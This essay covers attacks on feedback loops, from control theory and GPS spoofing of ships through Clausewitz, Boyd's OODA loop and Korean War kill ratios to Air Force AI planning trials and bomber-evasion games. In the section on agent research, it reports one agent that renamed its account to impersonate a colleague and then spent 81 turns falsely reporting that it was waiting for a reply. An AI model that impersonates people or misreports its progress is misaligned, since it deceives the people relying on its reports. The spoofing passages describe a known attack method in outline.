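# Adversaries who deny, delay or falsify an agent's feedback

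## What is closed-loop correction, and how can an opponent attack it?

Closed-loop correction is a method of acting under uncertainty. An agent acts, observes the result, and uses that observation, called feedback, to correct what it does next. Thermostats and aircraft autopilots work this way, and so do military commanders and AI programs that carry out long tasks on a computer. The method copes well with bad luck and the agent's own mistakes, so long as the feedback is true and arrives in time. In war, computer security and many games, an opponent has good reason to delay, falsify or block it. Military theorists, control engineers, game theorists and AI researchers have each studied parts of this problem, mostly in their own vocabularies.

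### Open loop, closed loop and replanning

A control engineering textbook from Pearson classifies systems by the information the controller uses. An open-loop controller does not measure what it controls. A toaster, for example, runs for two minutes whatever the state of the bread. A closed-loop controller uses such measurements to make its next decision, as a thermostat does with room temperature. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of an online companion to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, defines the same terms by how the parts connect. Systems that influence each other in a cycle form a closed loop, and the loop is open when something breaks the cycle. On this definition, a closed-loop system can become open-loop while running, for instance when a sensor fails.

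With feedback, a controller doesn't need to know in advance what will go wrong. It compares the actual value with the desired one and acts on the difference, which works even if the system has changed since it was designed. FBSwiki also lists drawbacks of feedback, which can make a system unstable if used badly and lets sensor noise affect the system's behavior. Once a controller acts on a sensor's readings, errors in those readings affect what the machine does.

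Correction in the narrow sense brings the agent back to its old plan, while replanning means making a new plan from the latest observation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes this kind of recovery as noticing a wrong step and repairing it before it compounds. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each step works 99% of the time, and all of them have to work. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If the agent checks each step and repeats it once after a failure, and failures are independent, a step fails both times only once in 10,000 tries, and the plan succeeds about 99% of the time. This improvement depends entirely on the checks. If an opponent makes every check return "done", the agent never repeats a step, and the chance of success drops back to 37%.

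Language models have the same difficulty with longer plans. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) tested plans of 2 to 16 steps and found that every model succeeded less often as the plans got longer. At lengths from 2 to 14, models did better if they received corrections from a verifier, a program that checks a plan against formal rules. All the models did poorly on the longest plans. Doubling the permitted answer length substantially improved the results of models with feedback, but hardly helped the others.

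Even in deterministic settings, where nothing happens by chance, agents' early short-sighted choices grew into failures in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026). Agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered, while those that compared whole sequences of steps before choosing recovered consistently. In control terms, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes the language model by itself as open loop and says that only the harness, the software that runs the model's actions and returns the results, closes the loop. That is a little strong, since a model can catch a slip by rereading its own reasoning, but it holds for anything that happens in the outside world.

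The agent also has to use the feedback it receives. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error turned up before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model did the tracing. The sample includes only failed runs, so the figures don't show how often agents catch their mistakes. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Although nobody was deceiving it, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

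### A boat that drifts

As a numerical example, suppose a boat should follow a line due north. Each hour, wind and water carry it east or west by a random distance that averages zero and has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of the drift) of 1 km. Each hour's drift is independent of the others.

With a genuine position fix every hour, the navigator sees how far the boat has drifted and corrects for that distance over the next hour. The boat drifts about another 1 km during that hour, so the error at each fix stays near 1 km however long the voyage lasts.

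Without any fix, the drifts accumulate, though they partly cancel because some go east and some west. If the drifts are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. After 25 hours the variance is 25 km², and the typical error is its square root, 5 km.

Suppose instead that the fixes are accurate but four hours old by the time the correction takes effect. The navigator can cancel all but the last four hours of drift, which leaves an error of about 2 km, but only if he keeps track of the corrections he has already ordered. If he forgets them and steers each hour against the drift shown by the old fix, he corrects for the same drift four times. A single drift of 1 km to the east then sends the boat 3 km west, later 8 km east, and so on in widening swings. Control engineers worry about this instability, which can occur even when every fix is accurate.

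Finally, suppose the fix always places the boat 3 km too far east. A boat on its line appears to be 3 km east of it, so the navigator steers west until the chart looks right. The boat settles 3 km west of its course while its instruments show it on course. The readings scatter by about 1 km around the line, just as they would on a well-steered boat with unfalsified fixes.

On a long voyage, this lie is still better than no fix at all. The false fixes misplace the line but still track the boat's movements correctly, so the error stays close to 3 km. Without fixes, the error passes 3 km after about ten hours. A liar who can vary the offset is far more dangerous. If the false fix moves another kilometer east every hour, the navigator steers another kilometer west to correct for it, and after 25 hours he is about 25 km off while his chart shows nothing wrong.

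### When an opponent chooses the drift

So far the drift has been random. Now suppose an opponent no stronger than the water chooses it, and can push the boat 1 km each hour in any direction. If he pushes the same way for 25 hours, an uncorrected boat ends up 25 km off its line, rather than the 5 km typical of random drift. If each random drift were exactly 1 km and a coin toss decided between east and west, all 25 would go the same way about once in 17 million voyages, whereas the opponent can make this happen every time. Over n hours, the typical error from random drift grows like the square root of n, while the error an opponent can cause grows like n.

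A steady current would also push the same way every hour, so drift in one direction doesn't prove malice. But a current stays the same when the navigator adjusts his course, so he can measure it and allow for it. An opponent can wait for him to make that allowance and then push the other way.

But this opponent does little harm to a navigator with honest hourly fixes. Each push appears in the next fix and the navigator corrects for it, so the error never exceeds 1 km. A push too strong for the engine would cause a larger error, but through a lack of power rather than information. With fixes four hours old, the same opponent causes an error of 4 km, whereas chance typically caused 2 km.

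A line of algebra keeps two sorts of hostility apart. Write x for the boat's position, u for the navigator's correction and w for the drift. Then next hour's position is x + u + w, and the navigator chooses u after seeing a reading y, which ought to equal x. An opponent who picks w changes the world between observations. An opponent who interferes with y attacks the feedback itself, and he can do so in three ways:

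- **Denial**: the observation never arrives.
- **Delay**: it arrives late.
- **Falsification**: it arrives and is untrue.

### Attacks on real control systems

Engineers who study sabotage make much the same distinctions. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, model a physical attack as an extra force on the machinery, and a deception attack as a change to the data passing between the machinery and its controller. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2019) likewise separates denial of service, which stops a signal, from deception, which alters it, and from direct attacks on the equipment. Neither scheme treats delay as a separate class, but Teixeira and colleagues define the availability of data as timely access to it, so a late reading would count as a loss of availability.

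Some attacks fit more than one category. In a replay attack, the intruder records genuine measurements and later feeds them back to the controller as if they were new. This is easy to do because it requires no understanding of the system. A fully covert attack, one that leaves no trace in the data, requires an accurate model of the machinery, the controller and the alarm system. An opponent can also act on the world and on the feedback at once. Teixeira and colleagues cite a case in which attackers pumped water out of an irrigation system while corrupting the water-level measurements to hide the loss.

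The drifting boat has real counterparts. Dead reckoning means working out a position from course and speed alone, and navigators using paper charts usually reset it with a proper fix at least every hour. In June 1995 the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston, and shortly afterwards the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. Bhatti and Humphreys recount in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that the unit switched to dead reckoning and neither the crew nor the autopilot noticed. The ship strayed 31 km to the side of its course. Near Nantucket the crew misidentified one buoy, ignored the absence of another, and kept trusting the display even when a lookout sighted blue and white water ahead. The ship ran aground minutes later. Nobody had attacked it, but the loop had opened while the crew believed it was still closed, which is much worse than knowing that one has no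 fix.

In June 2013, Todd Humphreys and two graduate students at the University of Texas at Austin tried the deliberate version, by invitation, on a 65-meter yacht in the Mediterranean. *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (UT Austin News, 2013) describes how the team broadcast faint counterfeit GPS signals from the upper deck toward the ship's two antennas, then slowly raised their strength until the receivers followed them instead of the satellites. The false signals then made the yacht appear to have drifted off course. The crew corrected for the apparent drift, and each correction steered the ship away from its intended course. People aboard could feel the ship turn while the chart showed a straight line. After several rounds, the yacht was on a parallel track hundreds of meters from the intended one.

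The counterfeit signals set off no alarms on the bridge, whereas jamming would have. Bhatti and Humphreys add that a patient attacker can make the deception look like the effect of a slowly changing ocean current, which navigators expect to correct for. After the *Royal Majesty*, shipping adopted clearer warnings of signal loss and a second GPS unit as standard. Those are sensible remedies for an accidental fault such as a loose cable, but they do little against counterfeit signals, because no signal is missing and both units receive the same fake.

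### Uncertainty and friction in Clausewitz

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz described acting on poor feedback in *On War*, his unfinished treatise of 1832, long before control theory existed. He estimated that uncertainty hides three-fourths of the things on which action in war depends, and that chance keeps adding to this uncertainty. When events wreck a plan, the commander needs a new one but often lacks the data to make it and the time to gather more. More often, the news he receives is only enough to make him hesitate. It arrives piece by piece, so he knows more but feels less certain. Replanning is therefore difficult even when every report is honest.

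Clausewitz uses "friction" to mean the countless small difficulties that separate real war from war on paper and together make even the simplest thing hard. His first example involves no enemy. A traveler expects to cover two more stages before night, but finds no fresh horses at the second-to-last station, then meets hills and bad roads in the dark, and is glad to arrive at all. Clausewitz's military examples are mostly about weather. Fog hides the enemy or keeps a report from reaching the general, and rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

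Reports are often false too, but Clausewitz blames much of this on fear. People believe bad news more readily than good and exaggerate it as they pass it on. An inexperienced officer is lucky if his reports contradict one another, because then he examines them. If they agree, each seems to confirm the last, until he acts on an entirely false picture.

Denial, delay and falsification therefore all have innocent counterparts. Fog can hide an army or hold up a messenger, and a frightened scout can report twice as many enemy soldiers as there are. These innocent errors need not cancel out, because fear biases every report in the same direction.

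What Clausewitz calls the "living reaction" does require an enemy. The other side responds to each measure, which by its nature works against any regular plan. He lists this separately from the uncertainty of data, and it corresponds to the opponent who chooses the boat's drift. He rated deliberate deception low, arguing that false reports planted on the enemy usually have little effect in strategy and that a convincing feint ties up troops who may then be missing at the decisive point. The second argument rests on the troops a feint requires, so it carries less weight where a transmitter the size of a briefcase can do the deceiving.

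The phrase "fog of war" is not Clausewitz's. Eugenia Kiesling, a historian at West Point writing in Military Review (2001), counted four uses of "fog" in *On War*. Two refer to weather, one is a passing simile, and one describes uncertainty, in the passage about three-quarters of the factors, where an older English translation has "clouds". Later readers paired mental fog with physical friction. Kiesling thinks this pairing does harm, because Clausewitz counted uncertainty as part of friction, along with fear and exhaustion, and a commander who sees fog as only a shortage of information may expect better technology to clear it.

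John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, later described combat as a contest between cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the margins of his copy of Clausewitz, he asked why Clausewitz wanted only to overcome friction and never to magnify it for the enemy (Garard, 2023, *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*). Garard argues that friction is a condition of fighting and not something one side can unleash, although an adversary can create situations that bring more of it. On her reading, Boyd wanted the enemy's picture of the world to be as far from the truth as possible without the enemy noticing and correcting it.

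## Does the side with the faster decision cycle win?

In his early briefings, John Boyd came close to saying that the side with the faster decision cycle wins. He had flown F-86 fighters in Korea and taught air combat tactics, and after retiring from the US Air Force in 1975 he developed what he knew about dogfights into a general theory of conflict. He published almost nothing and presented the theory on slides that he kept changing. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), which Grant Hammond edited after Boyd's death, reproduces the 1987 slides. The theory has strongly influenced US military doctrine, but the best-known evidence for it, from the Korean War, is poor.

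### Boyd's four stages

The OODA loop is named after the initials of Boyd's four stages. An agent observes the situation, including the results of its last action, and orients by working out what the observations mean. Then it decides what to do and acts, which changes the situation and gives it something new to observe.

This is closed-loop correction with an extra stage, interpretation, which a thermostat doesn't need because a low reading can mean only one thing. A commander who hears of tanks on the coast road may take them for the main attack or a feint. Boyd thought the interpretation depended on a person's genetic heritage, culture and experience.

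Tempo is the speed of one side's decision cycle relative to the other's. In *Patterns of Conflict*, Boyd advised operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better yet, getting inside his loop. A fast enough attacker can make an opponent's feedback late without interfering with it. Suppose a headquarters needs six hours to turn a scout's report into troops on the road, and the attacker changes direction every two hours. By the time the troops set off, the attacker has changed direction three times since the scout saw him. The scout's report was truthful and nobody tampered with it, but the defenders are responding to a situation that no longer exists.

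Boyd expected this to affect people's minds as well. In his account, the slower side can't form a picture that fits what is happening, so it becomes confused and overreacts to some events and underreacts to others. Besides speed, he advised clouding or distorting what the adversary observes and stretching out the time he needs. For combat aircraft, that meant quick, clear sensors and a faint or misleading signature (the traces by which an enemy detects a plane). Boyd's program therefore included denial, delay and falsification, with speed as one means of causing delay.

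In June 1995 Boyd condensed his theory of the OODA loop into four slides, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*. Their diagram replaces the simple circle with a loop in which decisions and actions both feed back into observation, and orientation affects what the agent looks for as well as what it decides. One path runs from orientation straight to action, as when a trained pilot turns away from danger without stopping to choose. Alastair Luft, a Canadian officer, suggests in The Strategy Bridge's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* that a decision in this version is like a scientific hypothesis and an action is the test of it. If so, an opponent who fakes the result of an action spoils the target's next decision and also changes the beliefs the target will use to interpret later observations, including true ones.

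### How the US Marine Corps adopted the theory

The Marine Corps adopted Boyd's ideas early. Hammond recounts that for five years Boyd taught maneuver warfare to every officer who passed through the Marines' Basic Course. *Warfighting*, the Corps' 1989 doctrinal manual, says that anyone who consistently decides and acts faster gains a "tremendous, often decisive advantage". A note in the manual credits Boyd with the idea and adds that the advantage increases with each cycle, until events overcome the slower side.

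For the Marines, this was a reason to let junior commanders decide for themselves. A subordinate who knows what his senior wants to achieve can act on what he sees and report afterwards. This is faster than sending a report up the chain of command and waiting for an order. It also helps against an opponent who interferes with messages, because the subordinate no longer depends on an order that might arrive late or never.

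*MCDP 6* (1996), the U.S. Marine Corps' current manual on command and control, repeats the claim that the faster side's advantage grows. It describes the slower side as falling farther behind with each reaction, while its actions become "less relevant to the true situation".

A slower decision cycle doesn't by itself make a side fall further and further behind. If the headquarters in the example always acts on its newest report, it will still be six hours behind on the tenth day, as it was on the first. It falls further behind only if it works through old reports in order, or if each late response causes losses and confusion that slow the next one. Boyd expected this confusion, but that is an assumption about how people behave under pressure. A side that stays calm and replans from its latest observation might avoid it.

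According to the Marine Corps Association's *Warfighting 3.0*, Boyd suggested improvements to the 1989 manual, and General Charles Krulak enlisted him for a revision in 1997. In the new edition, the U.S. Marine Corps put "In general" in front of the sentence about faster decisions and warned officers not to rush when time isn't short. It also added a section on understanding how the enemy thinks, with a warning against assuming that every enemy thinks as Americans do. These changes put slightly less emphasis on speed and more on orientation.

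### The kill ratio in Korea

Boyd's most famous example came from the Korean War, in which American F-86 Sabres fought Soviet-built MiG-15s. The US Air Force claimed to have shot down about ten MiGs for every Sabre it lost. This puzzled Boyd, because the MiG climbed and accelerated better and the two planes seemed roughly equal overall. He concluded that Sabre pilots got through the decision cycle faster because their bubble canopy gave them a better view and their hydraulic controls let them switch quickly from one maneuver to another.

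Stephen Robinson argues in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* that this example did more than any other to make the theory popular. Robinson, an Australian Army historian and a critic of Boyd, had accepted the 10:1 figure in an earlier book and had to correct himself. He collected the estimates of later historians. Kenneth Werrell reduced the ratio somewhat, while Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson calculated separate figures for different opponents. Thomas McKelvey Cleaver put it far lower, though the range he gives varies slightly within his book.

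| Estimate | MiG-15s lost per F-86 lost |
|---|---|
| US Air Force claim | 10 |
| Werrell | 8.2 |
| Dildy and Thompson, overall | 5.8 |
| Dildy and Thompson, against two elite Soviet divisions | 1.4 |
| Dildy and Thompson, against all other MiG-15 units | 9.1 |
| Cleaver | 1.1 to 1.5 |

The wartime count favored the Americans in both kills and losses. According to Cleaver, the Air Force did not count a Sabre as a combat loss if it got back to base, even if it never flew again. From 1952, the Air Force also accepted gun-camera film as proof of a kill when nobody had seen the MiG crash, break up or lose its pilot. Officially, enemy action caused only 110 of the 224 Sabre losses, and the Russian historian Igor Seidov finds the remainder suspiciously large.

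Historians still disagree widely, since 5.8 is about four times the top of Cleaver's range. Michael Napier also rejects the 10:1 claim but declines to offer a replacement. He points out that the Sabres fought only MiGs, whereas the MiGs fought many types of aircraft, including bombers.

Much of what remains of the American advantage has explanations that don't involve faster decisions in a dogfight:

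- **Training.** American pilots were generally more experienced. The Soviets also replaced whole units at once, so when two elite divisions left in early 1952, the newcomers had no veterans to learn from.
- **Ambushes near airfields.** Sabre pilots waited above Chinese bases and attacked MiGs as they took off or landed. According to Seidov, two Soviet divisions suffered almost half their losses this way between January and August 1952.
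- **Instability.** At very high speed the MiG could flip over and go into a spin. A Sabre pilot who was firing at the time might credit his own guns, and a report of 1955 found many kills in which the Sabre pilot had never fired at all.

Dildy and Thompson's separate figures are the most informative. The elite Soviet divisions and the other units flew the same type of aircraft, yet the ratio was more than six times as high against the other units. If the canopy and the controls explained the result, they should have helped against everybody. This suggests that who was flying the MiG mattered a great deal, although the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because later Sabres had better controls than the early ones and there were more Sabres by the end of the war.

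Boyd's experience wouldn't have made him doubt the claim. He reached Korea in March 1953, four months before the armistice, and flew 29 missions while the Soviets were withdrawing and their remaining pilots were avoiding combat. But Captain Dick Becker, who had flown there in 1951, remembered the first year as a draw.

None of this refutes the theory. When the Army instructor Roger Spiller questioned the Korean figures in the early 1980s, Boyd replied that the idea had come from flight tests of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17. But he kept the Sabre and the MiG on his slides as one of three examples, alongside the German attack on France in 1940 and an Israeli raid of 1976. Even an accurate ratio of 10:1 would have been weak evidence, because it compares aircraft losses and does not measure how long any pilot took to decide.

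### When waiting pays

The German pilot Erich Hartmann, who holds the record with 352 official kills in the Second World War, had a four-step cycle of his own. He looked for an enemy, decided whether he could surprise him, attacked from very close range and broke away at once. If the enemy had already seen him, he took what he called a coffee break, staying out of the fight until he had a better chance. He considered dogfights a dangerous waste of time.

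Robinson presents Hartmann's method as an alternative to Boyd, and it shows that a pilot can do well by refusing to compete on speed. One ace's success doesn't prove that waiting is generally better. The method also depended on denying feedback to his victims, because a pilot who never sees his attacker gains nothing from deciding quickly.

Luft argues that timing matters more than raw speed. He cites the martial artist Bruce Lee, who advised fighters to move slowly until the opponent had adjusted to the pace and then to speed up suddenly. The slow phase misleads the opponent about how fast the fighter can move. Luft adds that speed can't help a decision-maker who has bad information or misreads good information, since he only reaches the wrong action sooner.

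His historical cases are less convincing. One is the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's fast but inflexible plan for a quick victory over France in 1914. Another is General Douglas MacArthur's rush into North Korea in 1950, which helped draw China into the war. Both cases show an army moving quickly, which is different from correcting its plan quickly. An army that marches fast on an old plan is using almost no feedback, and Boyd wouldn't have called that a fast cycle.

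Critics also object that it is hard to tell where one of an army's decision cycles ends and the next begins, because scouts keep watching while staff officers plan and guns fire. The Marines partly concede this in *MCDP 6*, which describes an organization with many decision-makers as having many loops running at once, at different speeds. An army's artillery may respond within minutes while its supply staff needs a week, and then there is no single answer to which army is faster. The delay between a particular event and the response to it is easier to define and measure, and Boyd's argument needs only that delay.

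Winning fights quickly also may not achieve anything larger. The MiG pilots' main job in Korea was to stop American bombers, and on many days they avoided the Sabres altogether. Cleaver judges that they ended the Americans' freedom to bomb North Korea at will. China also wanted to build an air force. It rotated all its MiG units through the war to give as many pilots as possible some experience, and accepted the losses. Within four years, a small force of trainees had become a large jet air force, a gain that a count of dogfights leaves out.

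### Speed or orientation?

Boyd's defenders reply that the critics are attacking a simplified version of his theory. *Boyd's Real OODA Loop* (Richards, 2018) quotes the scholar Frans Osinga, who described the race to complete the cycle as the popular interpretation of Boyd. In *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a later part of his briefings, Boyd called orientation "the most important part" of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Hammond adds that, for Boyd, rapidity included knowing when to slow down.

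This defense is fair to the later Boyd, but the popular version also comes from him, since his own slides advise operating at a faster tempo. More accurately, he held both views and came to put more weight on orientation.

If experience is part of orientation, the change also makes the theory fit the Korean War, where the Sabres did much better against inexperienced pilots. But orientation could then become a name for any advantage the winner had. If a victory can be explained by speed when the winner was fast and by orientation when he was slow, no outcome could disprove the theory.

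To avoid this, researchers have to measure orientation before the outcome is known. In a war game, for example, the organizers could stop play, ask each side where the enemy is and what it intends, and compare the answers with the truth. They could also vary speed and orientation separately by giving some teams fast planning tools and others slow ones, then starting half of each group with a true picture of the enemy and half with a false one. Fast teams with a false picture should beat slow teams with a true one if speed matters most, and lose to them if orientation does.

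The quality of the feedback would matter too. A fast team with a false picture acts on its mistake sooner, but it also sees the results sooner and may correct itself while a slow team is still planning. If the opponent also fakes those results, however, a faster cycle only gives the team false confirmation more often. A good experiment would therefore include games with an opponent who falsifies results, because the two readings of Boyd should differ most in those games.

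### Trials of AI in military planning

The US Air Force has recently timed military planners working with and without AI, in trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. ExecutiveGov reported that battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with AI prototypes that software companies had built during the event. This order is a weakness because people may do better the second time simply from practice.

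In the second trial, DASH 2, human staff and AI tools produced courses of action, which are plans for striking a set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* attributes these figures to Major General Robert Claude, who gave them at a conference. He added that not all the AI plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

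Henley (2025) gave a more enthusiastic official account in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reporting recommendations in under ten seconds and 30 times more options than human teams produced. That figure must come from a different count than Claude's, in which the machines produced about three times as many plans.

Checking for subtle errors can use up the time that a fast tool saves. If an officer needs two minutes to check each of the ten plans, the checking takes 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write three plans. The officer could skip the checks, but then the errors would stay in the plans.

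By DASH 3, in September 2025, the best AI tool planned faster and better than the humans. In the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the program's director, Colonel John Ohlund, reported that AI systems produced plans in under a minute and that the best of them reached 97% "viability and tactical validity". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

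That large difference in quality answers the worry that faster planning must produce worse plans. The comparison somewhat favors the machines, because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense also noted in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the scenario combined several services and domains in a way that Air Force training doesn't usually cover. The humans might have done better in a more familiar scenario.

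Planning is also only one part of the cycle. Suppose the whole cycle, from spotting a target to seeing the result of the strike, takes two hours, including 19 minutes of planning. Cutting the planning to one minute saves 18 minutes, or 15%, because aircraft still have to fly to the target and somebody has to find out what they hit. The gain is larger where planning is the bottleneck, for example when a staff has to deal with many targets at once.

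The Air Force continued the series in May 2026 with a larger event called MASH, which has "Multi-Decision" in place of "Decision" in its name. The analysis was still under way in July, but *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as seeing a significant acceleration in decisions. At another DASH that summer, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that workload data from the event support the view that air and space operators face much the same decision problems.

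These results don't show whether any of the scenarios included deception by the opponent. The speed and viability figures don't compare plans based on true reports with plans based on false ones. A plan can match aircraft, fuel and weapons to the reported targets perfectly and still send the aircraft to bomb decoys. An AI that plans in under a minute would send them sooner, and if the opponent also faked the damage, the AI would spend the next minute making a plan that wrongly assumed the strike had succeeded.

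## How much does late information cost against an opponent who can move?

The value of a faster decision cycle depends on what the opponent can do before the action takes effect. In the 1950s, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, calculated this for a ship trying to dodge a bomb. In *More on Emission Games*, Washburn (2020) thinks the idea came from the Battle of Midway, where B-17 bombers attacked the Japanese carrier *Hiryu* from 20,000 feet. The bombs took about a minute to fall, long enough for the carrier to maneuver a good deal, and every bomb missed.

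### The bomber and the battleship

Rufus Isaacs, in *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, imagined a battleship in mid-ocean with a bomber high above it. The captain knows the bomber is there but can't tell when it will release its only bomb. The bombardier has perfect aim, sees the ship's every move and can wait as long as he likes. The open ocean was too difficult to analyze, so Isaacs put the ship on a long row of points. Each turn the ship must step one point left or right, and the bomb lands a fixed number of turns after its release.

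The information lag is the number of moves an opponent can make between the agent's last observation and the effect of its action. It includes every source of delay, such as the time a bomber takes to spot a ship and aim, and the time the bomb takes to fall. Because the lag is measured in moves, a minute is a long lag against a nimble destroyer but hardly any lag against a tanker that needs several minutes to turn. In these terms, Boyd's advice on tempo was to keep one's own lag short and the enemy's long.

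If the lag is zero, the bomb always hits. With a lag of one, the ship can be in either of two places when the bomb lands, and the captain's best plan is to toss a coin before every move. If he went left 60% of the time, the bombardier could aim left and hit 60% of the time. Against a fair coin, neither aim hits more than half the time. The bombardier can also toss a coin, and then he hits half the time whatever the captain does.

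Game theorists call the result that each side can guarantee, or come as close to as it likes, whatever the other does, the value of the game. In this game, the value is a hit probability of one half. Both players need a randomized strategy, a rule that sets the probability of each move and leaves the move itself to chance. A fixed zigzag protects the ship only until the bombardier recognizes the pattern. The captain could publish his randomized rule without harm, as long as nobody sees how the coin lands.

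### Two moves of lag

With a lag of two, the ship can end up in three places: where it is now, two steps to the left, or two steps to the right. The captain would like to make all three equally likely, which would limit the bombardier to one hit in three. Isaacs explains why the captain can't keep doing this.

Suppose the ship's first step is to the left. For the three places two moves from the start to be equally likely, the captain must now continue left with probability 2/3 and turn right with probability 1/3. But the bombardier may be releasing the bomb at this moment, so the three places two moves from the ship's new position should be equally likely too. One of them is two steps to the right, and the ship can reach it only by moving right twice. The captain turns right a third of the time, so to reach that place a third of the time he must always move right again. A bombardier who sees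 a step left and then a step right therefore knows that the next move will be right. Only one of the two moves during the bomb's fall is still in doubt, so he can hit at least half the time.

A captain who knew the moment of release could make each position he might reach equally likely. *Near-optimal Finite Solutions to the Three and Four Step Discrete Evasion Games* (Goodson, 1983) gives the resulting hit probability as 1/(n + 1) for a lag of n moves. Without knowing the moment of release, the captain needs a rule that is nearly as good and that he can follow indefinitely.

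Suppose he keeps his last direction with probability p and turns with probability 1 − p, on every move. Two moves later, the ship is in one of three places:

- Two steps further on, if it continues twice. The probability is p².
- Back at its present position, if it continues and then turns, or turns twice. The probability is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which simplifies to 1 − p.
- Two steps behind, if it turns and then continues. The probability is p(1 − p).

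The place behind is always less likely than the present position, so the bombardier can ignore it. A larger p makes the place ahead more likely and the present position less likely. The captain does best when these two probabilities are equal, so p² = 1 − p, which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The place ahead and the present position then each have a probability of 0.382, and the place behind has 0.236.

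If the captain tosses a fair coin instead, the ship ends up two steps ahead with probability 1/4, at its present position with probability 1/2, and two steps behind with probability 1/4. The bombardier aims at the present position and hits half the time, as he did with a lag of one. The extra move doesn't help the captain because steps to the left and right often cancel. Moving too steadily also helps the bombardier. At p = 0.8, a bomb aimed two steps ahead hits 64% of the time.

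The captain's rule limits every bombardier to 38.2%. Proving that this is the game's value also requires a strategy that gets the bombardier that much. According to Thomas Ferguson's *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag*, Lester Dubins first solved the game in 1953, and Isaacs and Samuel Karlin solved it independently by another method. Ferguson's own proof gives an explicit strategy for the bombardier.

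A bombardier who picks one of the three places at random hits a third of the time. Even a short version of Ferguson's plan does better:

1. In about 15 of every 100 attacks, the bombardier drops the bomb at once on the ship's present position.
2. In about 42, he lets the ship make one move. Then he tosses a coin and aims either at its new position or two steps further on.
3. In the rest, he lets it make a second move. If the ship has turned back to where it began, he drops the bomb by the same coin rule. If it has kept going, he starts the whole plan again.

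This plan hits at least 36.6% of the time whatever the captain does, because a ship that turns back to avoid the later bombs may sail under the first one. Longer plans come as close to 38.2% as the bombardier likes, but none reaches it, because he can always improve his chances slightly by waiting a little longer, and if he waits forever he never drops the bomb.

### Longer lags

For a lag of three, the value is about 29% for practical purposes. Ferguson could only show that it lies between 0.284 and 0.294. Goodson reports a narrower range by Joseph Bram, from 0.28423 to 0.28903. *The discrete evasion game with three-move lag* (Lee and Lee, 1990) lowered the upper limit again with a rule for the captain that uses 400 separate probabilities. Thirty years later, Washburn still described the game as unsolved, though well approximated.

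Scarf and Shapley (1956), in *Games with Partial Information*, explain why a longer lag makes games with delayed information so much harder to analyze. With a lag of zero or one, the players keep returning to a point where both know the same facts, and a mathematician can treat the rest of play as a new game. With a lag of two or more, they never reach such a point, because each player always knows something the other doesn't.

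| Lag in moves | Hit probability if the captain knew the moment of release | Hit probability if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.382 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.284 to 0.289 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.237 |

The first move of lag lowers the bombardier's chance of a hit from 100% to 50%. The second lowers it by about 12 more percentage points, and the third by another 9 or 10. Cutting the lag from four moves to three therefore gains him less than 9 points, compared with 50 for cutting it from one to zero. Similarly, a headquarters that halves its planning time may gain little if the enemy can still move twice before the order takes effect.

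### More choices for the ship

The captain has only two choices per move on a line. Ferguson also solved the game for a honeycomb grid, where three edges meet at every point. With a lag of two, the captain should go back to the point he has just left with probability 0.172 and take each of the other two edges with probability 0.414. The value falls to 0.172, less than half the value on the line with the same lag. It is also lower than the value on the line with a lag of four, which is at least 0.2.

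Ferguson's result doesn't depend on the size of the sea. It also holds for a ship confined to the 20 corners of a dodecahedron, because three edges meet at each corner there too. The captain does benefit from having more choices at each move. The result doesn't extend to a square grid, where two different routes can lead to the same point. Ferguson listed that game as unsolved in 1967, along with the version in which the ship may stay still.

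### Prediction in place of fresh information

A lag does not reduce accuracy against a target whose course is predictable. If a ferry always steams straight ahead, the bombardier can hit it every time by aiming two steps in front for a lag of two and ten steps in front for a lag of ten.

Moving at random doesn't protect a target if the attacker can observe each move before he fires. Washburn (1971), in *An Introduction to Evasion Games*, considers a ship on a line that can move at any speed up to a maximum. If its captain picks a speed at random and holds it for exactly as long as a bomb takes to fall, the bombardier can wait for the change, measure the new speed and work out where the ship will be when the bomb lands. Changing speed at random very often works no better, because the changes average out and the ship stays close to where it was.

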